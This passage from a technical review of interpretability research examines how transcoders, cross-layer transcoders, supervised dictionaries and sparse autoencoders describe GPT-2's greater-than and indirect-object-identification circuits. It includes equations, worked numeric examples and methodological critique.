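$$\frac{e^{\,l_y + c}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,l_{y'} + c}} = \frac{e^{\,l_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\,l_{y'}}}$$

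The damage must come from somewhere else. The feature may not be perfectly flat, or it may disturb layer 11. It could also act through the normalization before the output, which shrinks every other contribution when a large one is added to the residual stream.

Dunefsky and colleagues also show that the transcoder performs better with feature 5315 removed, but this shouldn't count as its real result. They identified the feature from its effect on these same prompts, and they made no such correction for the neurons, although some of the 3,072 probably lower the score too. A fair comparison would use half of the prompts to find and drop the most harmful units from both lists, then compare the lists on the other half.

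Removing the feature also confuses describing the model with improving the score. A circuit is supposed to describe what GPT-2 does, including whatever works against the right answer, which is why the IOI circuit includes the negative name movers. If feature 5315 represents something that MLP 10 does, deleting it raises the score but makes the description less faithful. If it doesn't, the dictionary contains a feature that misdescribes the layer on the task under study, and the feature's high variance would have led a researcher to include it. The remaining claim is that up to about two dozen features do better than the same number of neurons, on one task and in one layer. The features were also chosen from a larger pool, since the transcoder has 24,576 of them.

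*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes even this claim less secure. It compared neurons with SAE features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Some earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as the neuron baseline. Using the activations inside the layer instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A gap between neurons and SAE features remained until Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons with RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one when calculating gradients. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness (the circuit alone preserves the logit difference) and completeness (the rest of the model can't do the task without it).

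Dunefsky and colleagues had already used the activations inside the layer, so the first correction doesn't affect their comparison, but the second might. A list of neurons can perform badly because neurons are poor units or because the ranking puts the wrong ones first, and we can't tell which from the 2024 comparison. However, Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders, and nobody seems to have rerun the greater-than comparison with a better ranking.

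It's also possible that some of the layer 10 features are copies of the important neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* includes a case study of how Llama 3.1 8B does addition, which earlier work had traced to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. In the transcoders examined, most of the features that wrote to the relevant part of the layer's output were near copies of those neurons. They were also the only ones with strong causal effects, and ablating their contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. If GPT-2's MLP 10 is similar, the features for ranges of years may largely be copies of Hanna and colleagues' neurons. This may not hold, because GPT-2's MLP layers have a simpler design than Llama's, but comparing each feature's weights with those of the neurons should be nearly enough to check.

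The same paper suggests testing whether feature 5315 reappears when the transcoder is retrained from a different random starting point. When two transcoders were trained this way on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 20,000 of some 256,000 features had a close match in the other run, and most of those were near copies of neurons. If feature 5315 disappeared after retraining, it would be hard to defend as part of what GPT-2 computes, but if it came back, removing it would be harder to justify.

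### Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder

Goodfire's researchers trained a CLT on 100 million tokens of web text, with 49,152 features in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. On average, 79 features are active per token. When the CLT replaces the MLP layers, the model's token accuracy is 59%, similar to what Ameisen and colleagues reported for their own models.

They built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they took the 16 features with the strongest edges to it. This gave 160 features before they removed duplicates, and they hand-picked the clearest or most interesting ones. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different start years and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered every possible two-digit answer.

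The table lists the nine features they describe. If the numbering runs through the layers in order, it gives each feature's layer. The one layer that Goodfire states fits this ordering.

| Feature | Layer | Start years for which it is active | Effect on the predicted year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | 8 | little dependence on the year | raises years above 12, especially above 60 |
| 407684 | 8 | little dependence on the year | raises years above about 15, lowers the rest |
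| 451291 | 9 | many, with gaps | mostly raises years above 39 |
| 461858 | 9 | 6 to 14 | raises 10 to about 30, lowers later years |
| 349410 | 7 | 11 only | raises years around 11 |
| 402486 | 8 | below 27 | raises small numbers, lowers large ones |
| 399423 | 8 | odd years | raises even years, lowers odd ones |
| 456115 | 9 | not stated | raises multiples of five, lowers numbers next to them |
| 475549 | 9 | mostly years ending in 1 | raises years ending in 2 |

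Like the reference circuit, the graph runs from the start year to the last token, and many of its features favour large numbers. On general text, feature 407684 is active just before the largest number in a sequence, whether the numbers are years, prices, percentages or measurements. Hanna and colleagues had also found that the reference circuit isn't specific to years. On prompts about the price of a luxury good that "ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17", the model recovered 88.9% of its performance with only the year circuit's connections intact. Goodfire produced the graph from a single prompt, without the patching experiments that the original study needed.

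But the features differ from the neurons. The contributions of Hanna and colleagues' leading neurons vary with the start year across the whole range, while Goodfire's most influential features hardly change and others are active only in a narrow band of start years. The parity and multiples-of-five features have no obvious counterpart in the earlier study. Feature 402486 seems to work against the task, yet it ranked 14th of 137 features for one of the likely answers.

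The features also differ in location. If the layers in the table are right, none of the nine is in layer 10, where Dunefsky and colleagues found theirs, or in layer 11. A cross-layer feature in layer 8 can replace computation that the model does in later layers. But features in layers 7 and 8 can't get the start year from head 9.1, which runs after them, so they depend on earlier heads, such as 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9. Those heads are in the reference circuit, but the per-layer transcoders picked out a different route.

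### Why the two accounts differ

Goodfire compared individual features with individual neurons, and this makes the contrast look larger than it is. The number in each cell of its heatmaps, for start year YY and predicted year ZZ, comes from

$$H_f(\text{YY}, \text{ZZ}) = a_f(\text{YY}) \,\Big(\sum_{\ell'} W_{\text{dec},f}^{\ell \to \ell'} \cdot u_{\text{ZZ}}\Big)$$

where $a_f$ is the feature's strength, the sum adds up what it writes to its own layer $\ell$ and all later ones, and $u_{\text{ZZ}}$ is the direction the model uses to score the year ZZ. Only the first factor depends on the start year. Every row of the heatmap is therefore the same pattern at a different strength, and since a ReLU feature is never negative, the pattern can't even change sign. Feature 425104 raises 62 when the start year is 90, which is wrong, but any feature that raises 62 has to do this unless it is inactive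 at 90. Neurons have nearly the same limitation. Hanna and colleagues got a rough greater-than pattern only by adding up ten neurons, and Goodfire reports no such sum for its features. Without it, nobody can tell whether the CLT's account is messier than the neuron account or just a different way of dividing up the same total.

Feature selection is probably the main reason for the difference. Hanna and colleagues scored a neuron by how much the answer changed when they replaced its contribution with the one from a prompt with the start year 01. A neuron that contributes the same for 01 as for 32 scores zero, however much it favours large numbers. Dunefsky and colleagues' ranking by variance also excludes such units. Goodfire ranked features by their contribution to likely answers without comparing prompts, so a general preference for large numbers counted in full. The real MLP layers may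 contain the same preference, but the earlier methods would not have shown it.

The strange features are less strange for a similar reason. GPT-2 doesn't give all valid years equal probability; its probabilities fall off 15 to 20 years after the start year. For 1711 the likely answers are therefore small numbers, and a feature that raises small numbers and lowers large ones helps to produce them. The original metrics could hardly have detected an effect of parity. Cutoff sharpness compares the years just above and just below the start year, which are either both even or both odd, and the probability difference adds up all the years on each side. GPT-2 may give higher probability to even years when the start year is odd, or to round years in general. Its output probabilities would show whether it does, without any dictionary.

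Goodfire names the single prompt as a limitation and suggests that combining scores from many prompts might remove distractors and give a circuit more like the original. The result would probably look more like the original, because averaging favours features that matter for many start years. Feature 349410, which matters only for 11, would drop out, but it would still be active on the 1711 prompt. An averaged circuit can therefore look cleaner because it omits narrow features that contribute to the output on individual prompts. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", records of how a model handled one input, and don't expect a single graph to reveal a general algorithm.

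Goodfire's other suggestion is that the heatmaps measure features in isolation. Its researchers were puzzled that feature 425104 is active before larger years in general text but shows little dependence on the start year in the heatmap. These observations needn't conflict. The next token should be a later year on every test prompt, so a feature for "a larger number comes next" should be active on all of them, whatever the start year. Isolation is a worse explanation for feature 349410, which is active before many different numbers under 30 in general text but only for 11 on the test prompts. The way a feature's effect on the output is measured can't change when the feature is active. More likely, the feature depends on something in the surrounding text that is the same in all the war sentences.

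Even if the logit measure was not designed for CLTs, it correctly computes a feature's direct effect by adding up what the feature writes to every layer. But it omits the feature's effect on later features, which could be large for features in layers 7 and 8. In the original model, patching MLP 8's direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its paths through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. Removing a feature from the replacement model and running the rest would capture both kinds of effect, but Goodfire reports no such experiment. It also doesn't report whether the replacement model can still do the task without the error terms that correct its outputs, a test that Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder did not fully pass.

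There may still be a real difference in how the CLT breaks up the computation, and its training gives some reason to expect one. The sparsity penalty discourages having many features active at once, but not having many in the dictionary. With 589,824 available, a CLT can use a separate feature for each small group of start years, and activating a few well-fitted, specialized features may incur a smaller penalty than activating a larger number of general ones at graded strengths. Lindsey and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the narrow features. They say transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure, as they have seen with addition. Other researchers found that models arrange numbers along a helix, but attribution graphs show "lookup table features" for particular combinations of inputs.

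It is uncertain how much structure in GPT-2 the transcoder could have broken up, because Hanna and colleagues could not show that the model relies on the curve along which the start years lie. When they removed all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. They thought the MLP layers might work partly as a lookup table of memorized answers. One would expect such a table to contain a feature that is active only for 11, but one would also expect the sparsity penalty to produce that feature without a table, so finding it does not show whether the table exists.

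Cross-layer features can also misrepresent a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* offers some evidence from real models. In CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). The researchers take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections don't match the model's own computation, though they call the result preliminary. However, Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs for GPT-2 gave better attribution graphs than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters, as measured by how much of the path from input to output runs through features rather than error terms. This score measures how complete a graph is, so a graph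 can score well even if it puts steps in the wrong layers.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, makes it easier to repeat the greater-than study with several prompts. It trains CLTs on GPT-2 that explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. So far, newer work has used the task for other purposes. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 so that its heads attend to fewer tokens, then built ten CLT graphs for greater-than and three other kinds of task. The ordinary model needed 3.4 times as many heads to account for 90% of the attribution. Retraining makes the graphs smaller but changes the model, so Hanna and colleagues' map may no longer apply to it. The most direct test would use prompts on which the original circuit produces errors. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", for example, GPT-2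 uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a later year. If the CLT's features for large numbers represent that circuit, they should also be active on these prompts, and removing them should reduce the error.

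## Building a supervised dictionary from the known circuit

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) got around the mismatch between features and attention heads by turning the IOI circuit into a dictionary. The circuit implies which properties of a prompt the model tracks. They labeled prompts by those properties, computed one feature for each value of each property (such as "the IO name is Mary"), and checked that the features describe and control the model well. This supervised dictionary breaks an activation into the same kind of parts as an SAE does, so the two can be compared directly.

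They call the supervised dictionary a "skyline", a standard for how well a dictionary can do on the task, though not a strict upper limit. An SAE could in principle do better because it can vary a feature's strength, whereas a supervised feature always has the same strength when it is active. In a follow-up paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, Makelov (2024) found that the best SAEs come close to the skyline.

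### One feature for each value of each property

The dictionary uses three properties: the IO name, the S name, and the order of the two names, meaning whether the IO comes first (ABBA prompts) or second (BABA prompts). These are the properties that the heads in the reference circuit pass along. For the prompt that begins "When Mary and John", the dictionary approximates an activation, such as the output of one head at one token, as

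$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{S}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{order}=\text{IO first}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over the task's prompts. Exactly three features are active on each prompt. Makelov and colleagues kept the features' strengths fixed because a name either is "Mary" or isn't.

The simplest way to compute a feature is to average the activations of all prompts that have the value in question and subtract the overall average:

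$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\big[a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p)=\text{Mary}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[a(p)\big]$$

This is a mean feature. It works if the properties vary independently, because the effects of the S name and the order then average out. Makelov and colleagues generated their prompts this way, so they used mean features. For correlated properties they recommend a least-squares fit, which chooses all the features together to minimise the reconstruction error over $N$ prompts:

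$$\min_{u}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big\lVert a(p_k) - \bar{a} - \sum_{i} u_{i,\,v_i(p_k)} \Big\rVert_2^2$$

The inner sum runs over the properties, and $v_i(p_k)$ is the value of property $i$ in prompt $k$. In the best fit, each feature is the average of what remains after subtracting the other properties' features from the activations.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the prompts differ in two properties: the IO name (Mary or Anna) and the order.

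| Prompt | Activation | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, IO first | (7, 2.2) | (7, 2) |
| Mary, IO second | (5, 3.8) | (5, 4) |
| Anna, IO first | (3, −0.2) | (3, 0) |
| Anna, IO second | (1, 2.2) | (1, 2) |

The overall average is (4, 2). The two Mary prompts average (6, 3), so the feature for Mary is (6, 3) − (4, 2) = (2, 1). The same calculation gives (−2, −1) for Anna, (1, −1) for "IO first" and (−1, 1) for "IO second". The reconstruction of the first activation is (4, 2) + (2, 1) + (1, −1) = (7, 2). The true value is (7, 2.2), so the error is (0, 0.2).

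To change Mary to Anna in the first prompt, we subtract the old feature from the original activation and add the new one: (7, 2.2) − (2, 1) + (−2, −1) = (3, 0.2). The result is close to the true activation for Anna in the same order, (3, −0.2), but not exact because it keeps the first prompt's reconstruction error.

Correlations between properties distort the mean features. Suppose the reconstructions in the table are the true activations, Mary comes first in three prompts out of four, and Anna comes second in three out of four. The average for Mary is now (6.5, 2.5), so her feature is (2.5, 0.5), which is the correct feature plus half of the feature for "IO first". Changing Mary to Anna now takes (7, 2) to (2, 1), halfway between the activations for Anna first and Anna second, so editing the name also changes the order halfway. A least-squares fit recovers the correct features here, because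 they reproduce every activation without error.

An advantage of mean features over least squares is that the feature for a property doesn't depend on which other properties the researcher includes. Given enough data, a mean feature also shrinks to zero if a linear classifier couldn't predict the property from the activation, so adding an irrelevant property does little harm. Adding a redundant property is harmful, because if "order" appeared twice under different names, the reconstruction would count its effect twice.

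### Rebuilding and removing activations

Makelov and colleagues computed these dictionaries from 20,000 prompts for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the IOI circuit, and used another 5,000 prompts to check them. With 216 names, the three properties have 434 values in total, while each activation has only 64 numbers. (The paper also describes a test set with names that are absent from training. That can't apply to these checks, since a supervised dictionary has no feature for a name it was not built from.)

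They intervened on whole groups of heads that share a role, such as all the S-inhibition heads, because the effect of a single head can be too small to see. To test sufficiency, they replaced the activations with their reconstructions $\hat{a}$ and measured how much of the model's average logit difference, about 3.3 on these prompts, remained. To test necessity, they removed the reconstruction and kept only the average and the error, $\bar{a} + (a - \hat{a})$. If the error contains nothing useful for the task, this should do as much damage as mean ablation, which leaves only $\bar{a}$. The score is

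$$1 - \frac{\lvert \text{LD}_{\text{mean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{removed}} \rvert}{\lvert \text{LD}_{\text{mean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{original}} \rvert}$$

For example, if mean ablation lowered the logit difference from 3.3 to 0.5 and removing the reconstruction lowered it only to 0.9, the score would be 1 − 0.4/2.8, or about 0.86. Makelov and colleagues describe the supervised dictionaries as quite successful on both tests. Three features are therefore enough to replace these activations on this task, although they leave out the place, the object and everything else about the sentence.

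Neither test changes $\bar{a}$, which limits what they cover. This average is taken over IOI prompts, not the three-name prompts that Wang and colleagues used, so it includes the information that a name is repeated, and the dictionary has no feature for that. The supervised dictionary describes how IOI prompts differ from one another but not how they differ from other text.

### Swapping one feature for another

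A dictionary could reconstruct activations well and still be useless for changing one property at a time. With 216 names, the three properties have 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 combinations. A dictionary with one feature for each combination would reconstruct every activation from a single feature, but changing "Mary" to "Mike" would then mean replacing the whole activation.

Makelov and colleagues therefore tested edits like the one in the example, each of which removes one feature and adds another. They compared each edit with the true counterfactual, for which they ran the model on a prompt that differs only in the edited property, such as "When Mike and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and patched in its activations. The score is the share of prompts on which the edit and the patch lead to the same top prediction. They calculated the edited activations for a group of heads in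 advance and inserted them all at once, because otherwise an edit in layer 9 would have changed the inputs to layer 10, and a second edit there would overshoot.

The circuit predicts different results in different places.

| Activations edited | Property | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads | S name or order | weakens the signal against S |
| Values or outputs of S-inhibition heads | S name or order | weakens the signal against S |
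| Queries and keys of name movers together | S name or order | little, because queries and keys still match |
| Outputs of name movers | IO name | changes the answer to the new name |

In the first version of the paper, from 2024, Makelov and colleagues reported that the supervised edits agreed with the true counterfactual more than 80% of the time in every setting. This is most impressive for the IO name in the name movers' outputs, where an edit that did nothing would leave "Mary" as the answer and almost never agree. For the order, the figure is harder to judge without a baseline, because an edit that did nothing would also agree whenever the true patch is too weak to change the answer.

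For the S name, this problem makes the score nearly useless. Making no edit often agrees with the true counterfactual almost as well as the supervised edit does. The sum of token and position terms that Wang and colleagues fitted to their results suggests why. If "John" becomes a name that isn't in the prompt, the token signal no longer points to either candidate, but the position signal still points away from S1. Setting the token term to zero lowers the predicted logit difference from 3.30 to 2.31, which still makes "Mary" about ten times as probable as "John", so the top prediction stays the same whether or not the edit works. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) therefore leaves edits of the S name out of its later comparison. Comparing the logit difference after the edit with the one after the true patch would be more sensitive, because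 a drop from 3.30 to 2.31 would affect the score.

As a second check that doesn't depend on the model's answer, Makelov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the three properties from single activations. After an edit, the classifiers mostly gave the new value for the edited property and the old values for the other two. This is weaker evidence, because a linear classifier relies on much the same differences between averages as the features themselves.

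### Which features interact in attention

A supervised feature has a clear meaning by definition, so asking whether it is interpretable tests nothing. Makelov and colleagues asked instead whether the model's own weights combine the features in the way the circuit predicts. With the query and the key each written as an average plus three features, an attention score splits into 16 terms:

$$\frac{q^{T}k}{\sqrt{64}} \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_i^{T}u_j$$

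The $v_i$ are the parts of the query and the $u_j$ are the parts of the key. Kissane et al. and Ge et al. had split attention scores into pairs of learned features in the same way. Here the features have known labels, so one can tell from the circuit in advance which pairs should matter.

For name mover 10.0, most of the pairs that involve features are close to zero. Three kinds stand out:

| Query feature | Key feature | Attended token | Predicted by the circuit |
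|---|---|---|---|
| S name | S name | S1 | yes |
| Order | Order | S1 and IO | yes |
| IO name | IO name | IO | no |

The first two match the token signal and the position signal. The third is negative, so it lowers the head's attention to the correct name (IO). Because the head also attends less to the S name, it can effectively distinguish the two names only by their order. The other two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, do not show this inhibition of the IO name.

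Makelov and colleagues traced the unexpected signal, the IO name in head 10.0's query, to heads 9.6 and 9.9. The S-inhibition heads contribute the S name and the order to that query, but not the IO name. Once heads 9.6 and 9.9 have written "Mary" at the last token, head 10.0 attends to "Mary" less. This may help explain why the model still performs so well without its name movers. Ablating 9.6 and 9.9 would remove the inhibition, so head 10.0 should attend to the correct name more.

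The supervised dictionary therefore provided information beyond the circuit it was built from. However, other ways of computing the features gave less sparse and less interpretable patterns, so the clarity of the result depends partly on the choice of method. Also, nobody has shown by a separate intervention that the inhibition in head 10.0 affects the answer.

### Other properties that might fit

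The main objection to this approach is that researchers choose the properties. An SAE might score badly because it describes the same activations in different but equally good terms. Makelov and colleagues accept this, comparing such a test to "judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree". They reply that the choice is constrained, because a supervised dictionary has to pass the tests above before it can serve as a standard. They also let an SAE use whichever of its features work best for an edit, whatever those features mean. Finally, they argue that people would want to read and change properties such as the IO name in a model, so it is useful to know how well a dictionary handles them.

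They tried several alternatives. An obvious one, which used a separate property for each of the first, second and third names in the sentence, approximated the activations poorly. This makes sense because the task depends on whether the third name matches the first or the second, and a sum of separate features for the three names can't represent whether two of them match.

Another alternative ties each name to its position, with one feature for "the IO is Mary and comes first" and another for "the IO is Mary and comes second". This is more flexible, because the model could represent a name differently in the two positions. It can also imitate the original dictionary by giving half of the order feature to each name:

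$$u_{\text{Mary, first}} = u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\text{order}=\text{IO first}}$$

The features for the S name take the other half, and the sum is the same. The fitted features behaved much like this. The original dictionary's reconstructions explained 91% to 100% of the variance in the more flexible dictionary's reconstructions, depending on the type of head and activation. Letting names and positions interact therefore added little, which is evidence that the model mostly represents them separately.

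Adding features for the gender usually associated with each name brought no benefit in the tests either. But the activations might still contain large gender features with small corrections for individual names, in which case the supervised feature for "Mary" would be the sum of the two. Or each feature might stand for a pair of names, with every name belonging to two pairs. Either dictionary could reconstruct the activations and support edits, although changing a name would take more than one swap. The tests show that the three properties are a workable description, but they can't show that the model uses exactly these parts. Of the two types of SAE compared in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, the one that was better at edits had features slightly less similar to the supervised ones, which hints that the model may use different parts.

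The order property has a more specific problem. All three of Makelov and colleagues' sentence templates join the two names with "and", and Kissane and colleagues found that the position signal depends on that word. On these prompts, a feature labeled "IO first" and one labeled "the repeated name came after 'and'" would be active in exactly the same cases and would have the same vector. The supervised dictionary passes its tests under either label. Separating the two would require computing the features from prompts with several joining words and treating the joining word as a fourth property.

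## Sparse autoencoders measured against the supervised dictionary

Makelov and colleagues used their supervised dictionary as a standard for evaluating SAEs on the IOI task. They checked whether an SAE's reconstructions carry the information the model needs, whether swapping a few features changes one property of the prompt, and whether individual features match the three properties used to build the supervised dictionary (the IO name, the S name and the order of the two names).

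The paper's first version, from 2024, used simple SAEs with little tuning, which fell well short of the supervised features at editing. Better SAEs nearly closed the gap later that year, and the 2025 ICLR version includes them. On IOI, though, the improvement applies only to SAEs trained on the task's own prompts.

Makelov and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each location in the circuit, such as the queries or the output of a single head. The table describes their original SAEs.

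| | Task SAEs | Full-distribution SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20,000 IOI prompts | 250 million activations from web text |
| Features in the dictionary | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Active features per activation | mostly under 25 | mostly 2 to 12 |
| Performance recovered, relative to mean ablation | mostly over 80% of the logit difference on IOI | mostly 40% to 90% of the loss on web text |

In the full-distribution SAEs, between 20% and 90% of the features were almost never active, so the working dictionaries were smaller than they look.

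### Rebuilding the activations

The sufficiency test replaces activations with their reconstructions, and the necessity test removes the reconstructions. Both tests apply to SAEs unchanged because neither uses labels.

The 2024 version describes the task SAEs as significantly, but not disastrously, worse than the supervised dictionary. The ICLR version calls them good. Both versions report that the full-distribution SAEs did notably worse. Makelov and colleagues think this is because IOI prompts match the task much better than general text does. They also found that full-distribution SAEs with fewer active features usually did better on IOI, even when they recovered less of the model's performance on web text. Someone who chose an SAE by its performance on web text could therefore choose a worse one for studying this circuit.

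### Editing a property by changing few features

To change "Mary" to "Mike", a researcher with a supervised dictionary subtracts one feature and adds another. With an SAE, nobody knows in advance which features to swap, and there may be no single feature for "Mary". Makelov and colleagues therefore treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Take an original prompt $p_s$ and a target prompt $p_t$ that differs only in the property to be edited. The SAE reconstructs their activations as

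$$\hat a(p_s)=\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i u_i+b, \qquad \hat a(p_t)=\sum_{i\in T}\beta_i u_i+b$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the sets of active features, $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are strengths, and $b$ is a constant. The task is to choose features $R$ to remove and features $A$ to add, at most $k$ in total, that bring the original activation as close as possible to the target:

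$$\min_{R\subset S,\; A\subset T,\; |R\cup A|\le k}\;\Big\lVert a(p_s)-\sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i u_i+\sum_{i\in A}\beta_i u_i-a(p_t)\Big\rVert_2$$

With $k=2$, an SAE edit can remove one feature and add one, as a supervised edit does.

Finding the best set of changes is at least as hard as the subset-sum problem, which has no known fast solution, so the test uses a greedy algorithm that adds one change at a time. This algorithm can miss the best set, so the test can underrate an SAE. Suppose the activation has to move by (4, 4), and the available changes are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3). The algorithm first picks (3, 3), which leaves a distance of about 1.4. Adding either of the other changes then increases the distance, although (4, 0) and (0, 4) together would have reached the target exactly.

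The test is generous in other ways. The algorithm can pick different features on every prompt, even for the same change of name. It also uses the true target activation, which a supervised edit doesn't require. The algorithm is therefore useless for controlling a model in practice, because anyone who has the target activation can patch it in directly. But the test does show whether a small set of the SAE's features could make the change, regardless of what those features mean.

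An edit can also succeed trivially by replacing nearly everything in the activation. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues give each active feature a weight, which measures its share of the reconstruction:

$$\text{weight}(i)=\frac{(\alpha_i u_i)^{T}(\hat a-b)}{\lVert \hat a-b\rVert_2^2}$$

The weights of all active features add up to 1, and the size of an edit is the total weight of the features it removes. In the two-number example from the previous section, the features for Mary, (2, 1), and "IO first", (1, −1), add up to (3, 0). Mary's weight is (2 × 3 + 1 × 0)/9, or about 0.67, and the other feature's weight is about 0.33. Changing the name with these features removes only the Mary feature, so the size of the edit is about 0.67. An SAE edit of about that size would be just as targeted, while one close to 1 would also discard the order of the names.

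In the 2024 results, Makelov and colleagues allowed two, four or six changes for the task SAEs. That was enough to edit the order of the names, but the IO name changed only slightly. The results for the S name were mostly inconclusive because making no edit scores about as well as the supervised edit, except in the name movers' queries, where the SAE features failed. The most successful edits removed more weight than the corresponding supervised edits but didn't replace the whole activation.

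With the full-distribution SAEs, it often took 32 or more changes to produce a noticeable effect, and in some places 32 were not enough. The weight removed was often close to 1.

These numbers suggest where the problem lies. If IOI prompts activate about as many features as web text does, the original and target activations have at most about 24 active features between them, and a limit of 32 allows the algorithm to swap them all. The edited activation would then be

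$$a(p_s)-\hat a(p_s)+\hat a(p_t)$$

which is the target's reconstruction plus the original's reconstruction error. If even this fails to produce the new answer, the SAE must be missing much of the information that matters, and no choice of features could fix that. The poor reconstructions in the sufficiency test point the same way.

### A comparison with random directions

With 1,024 directions in a 64-dimensional space, a dictionary might allow some edits by chance. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs whose features kept their random starting directions. Training could still adjust when each feature was active and how strongly, but not the direction it added to the activation. These SAEs did much worse at editing than ordinary task SAEs, so the learned directions are useful for this task.

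The random-direction SAEs did about as well as the full-distribution SAEs, but the comparison is uneven. The random-direction SAEs were trained on IOI prompts, so they could fit their feature strengths to exactly the activations in the test, while the full-distribution SAEs had to describe all kinds of text. Learning from general text therefore gave no net advantage on this task over random directions with strengths fitted to the task. This doesn't mean the learned features are random, and other evidence suggests they aren't. The ICLR version keeps the random-direction control but no longer compares it with the full-distribution SAEs.

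### Matching features to properties

To test whether a feature has a recognizable meaning, Makelov and colleagues compare the set $F$ of prompts on which it is active with the set $A$ of prompts that have some property, such as "the IO name is Mary". Precision is the share of $F$ that has the property, and recall is the share of $A$ on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap F|}{|F|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap F|}{|A|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

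If a feature is active on 100 prompts, 90 of which have Mary as the IO, and the dataset contains 120 prompts with Mary as the IO, the feature's precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is about 0.82. The paper's usual threshold is an F1 score of 0.8, which means that precision and recall are both at least two thirds.

Labels could go beyond the three properties. A label could combine a name with its position ("the S name is John and comes first"), refer to the gender usually associated with a name, or cover a group of up to ten names (30 for full-distribution SAEs in the 2024 version). Each feature got its highest-scoring label. Flexible labels are fair to an SAE that divides names up differently, but they also make it easier to find a match. A feature that responds to ten unrelated names can score highly without having a meaning a person would recognize.

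Both kinds of SAE contained many features with high scores. The full-distribution SAEs had between 25 and 1,176 labeled features per location. The types of label also matched what each head does in the reference circuit. Duplicate-token heads had features for the repeated name, and induction heads had features for the order of the names. The S-inhibition heads and the name movers' queries also had features for the order. The name movers' values and outputs had features for the IO name.

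The features also showed some details that the head-level map did not. Almost all the features in the layer 0 duplicate-token heads were for the S name, while head 3.0 also had features for position. Head 7.3 was the only head with a significant number of gender features. In the name movers, the values mostly had features for names, while the keys had features for positions or for a name in a particular position. This fits the idea that a name mover uses position to find the right token and then copies the name from it.

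Makelov and colleagues also looked at how some features behave on ordinary web text. One feature in the name movers' outputs had looked like a feature for IO names that begin with "E". On web text, it was active just before words beginning with "E", earlier words beginning with "E" contributed most to activating it, and it raised the logits of such words. The label is only approximate. The best-matching group for what appears to be the same feature has 23 names, but only 12 begin with "E", and the others include "Jeremiah", "Keith" and "Dave". Makelov and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal.

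Knowing when a feature is active doesn't establish what it does, so the labeled features were also tested by intervention. In the task SAEs, keeping only features with an F1 score of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing those features caused much of the performance loss that mean ablation causes. The low threshold weakens this result. On a data set where half the prompts put the IO first, a feature that is active on every prompt has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for "IO first", which gives an F1 score of 0.67. That feature would count as interpretable even though it doesn't distinguish the two orders.

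In a further experiment, the researchers edited the name movers' outputs. When they replaced the features scoring at least 0.6 with those from a prompt with a different IO name, the model usually predicted the new name. This worked much less well with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8. But when they kept the features above 0.8 and replaced all the others, the model still predicted the original name. If only these outputs mattered, replacing the features above 0.8 should have changed the prediction just as reliably. The difference probably arises because the rest of the model is still processing the original prompt, so it takes fewer features to keep the original prediction than to change it.

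### Why readable features can be hard to edit with

Full-distribution SAEs can have hundreds of readable features for a location and still need 32 changes to edit it. This is because an F1 score measures when a feature is active, while editing depends on how much of the relevant information the feature carries. If the SAE's features account for half of what an activation contains about "Mary", they can all have perfect F1 scores, but removing them all will still leave the other half in the error term.

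The way an SAE divides names among its features also affects how many changes an edit needs. Makelov and colleagues judged that both kinds of SAE most resembled a dictionary with features for small, overlapping groups of names. Suppose "Mary" is the sum of a feature for Mary and Anna and a feature for Mary and Paul. Each feature can score a perfect 1 because labels can cover groups of names. But replacing "Mary" with "John" means removing two features and adding two others, so an edit limited to two changes leaves the name half changed. The number of changes grows with larger groups and more features per name.

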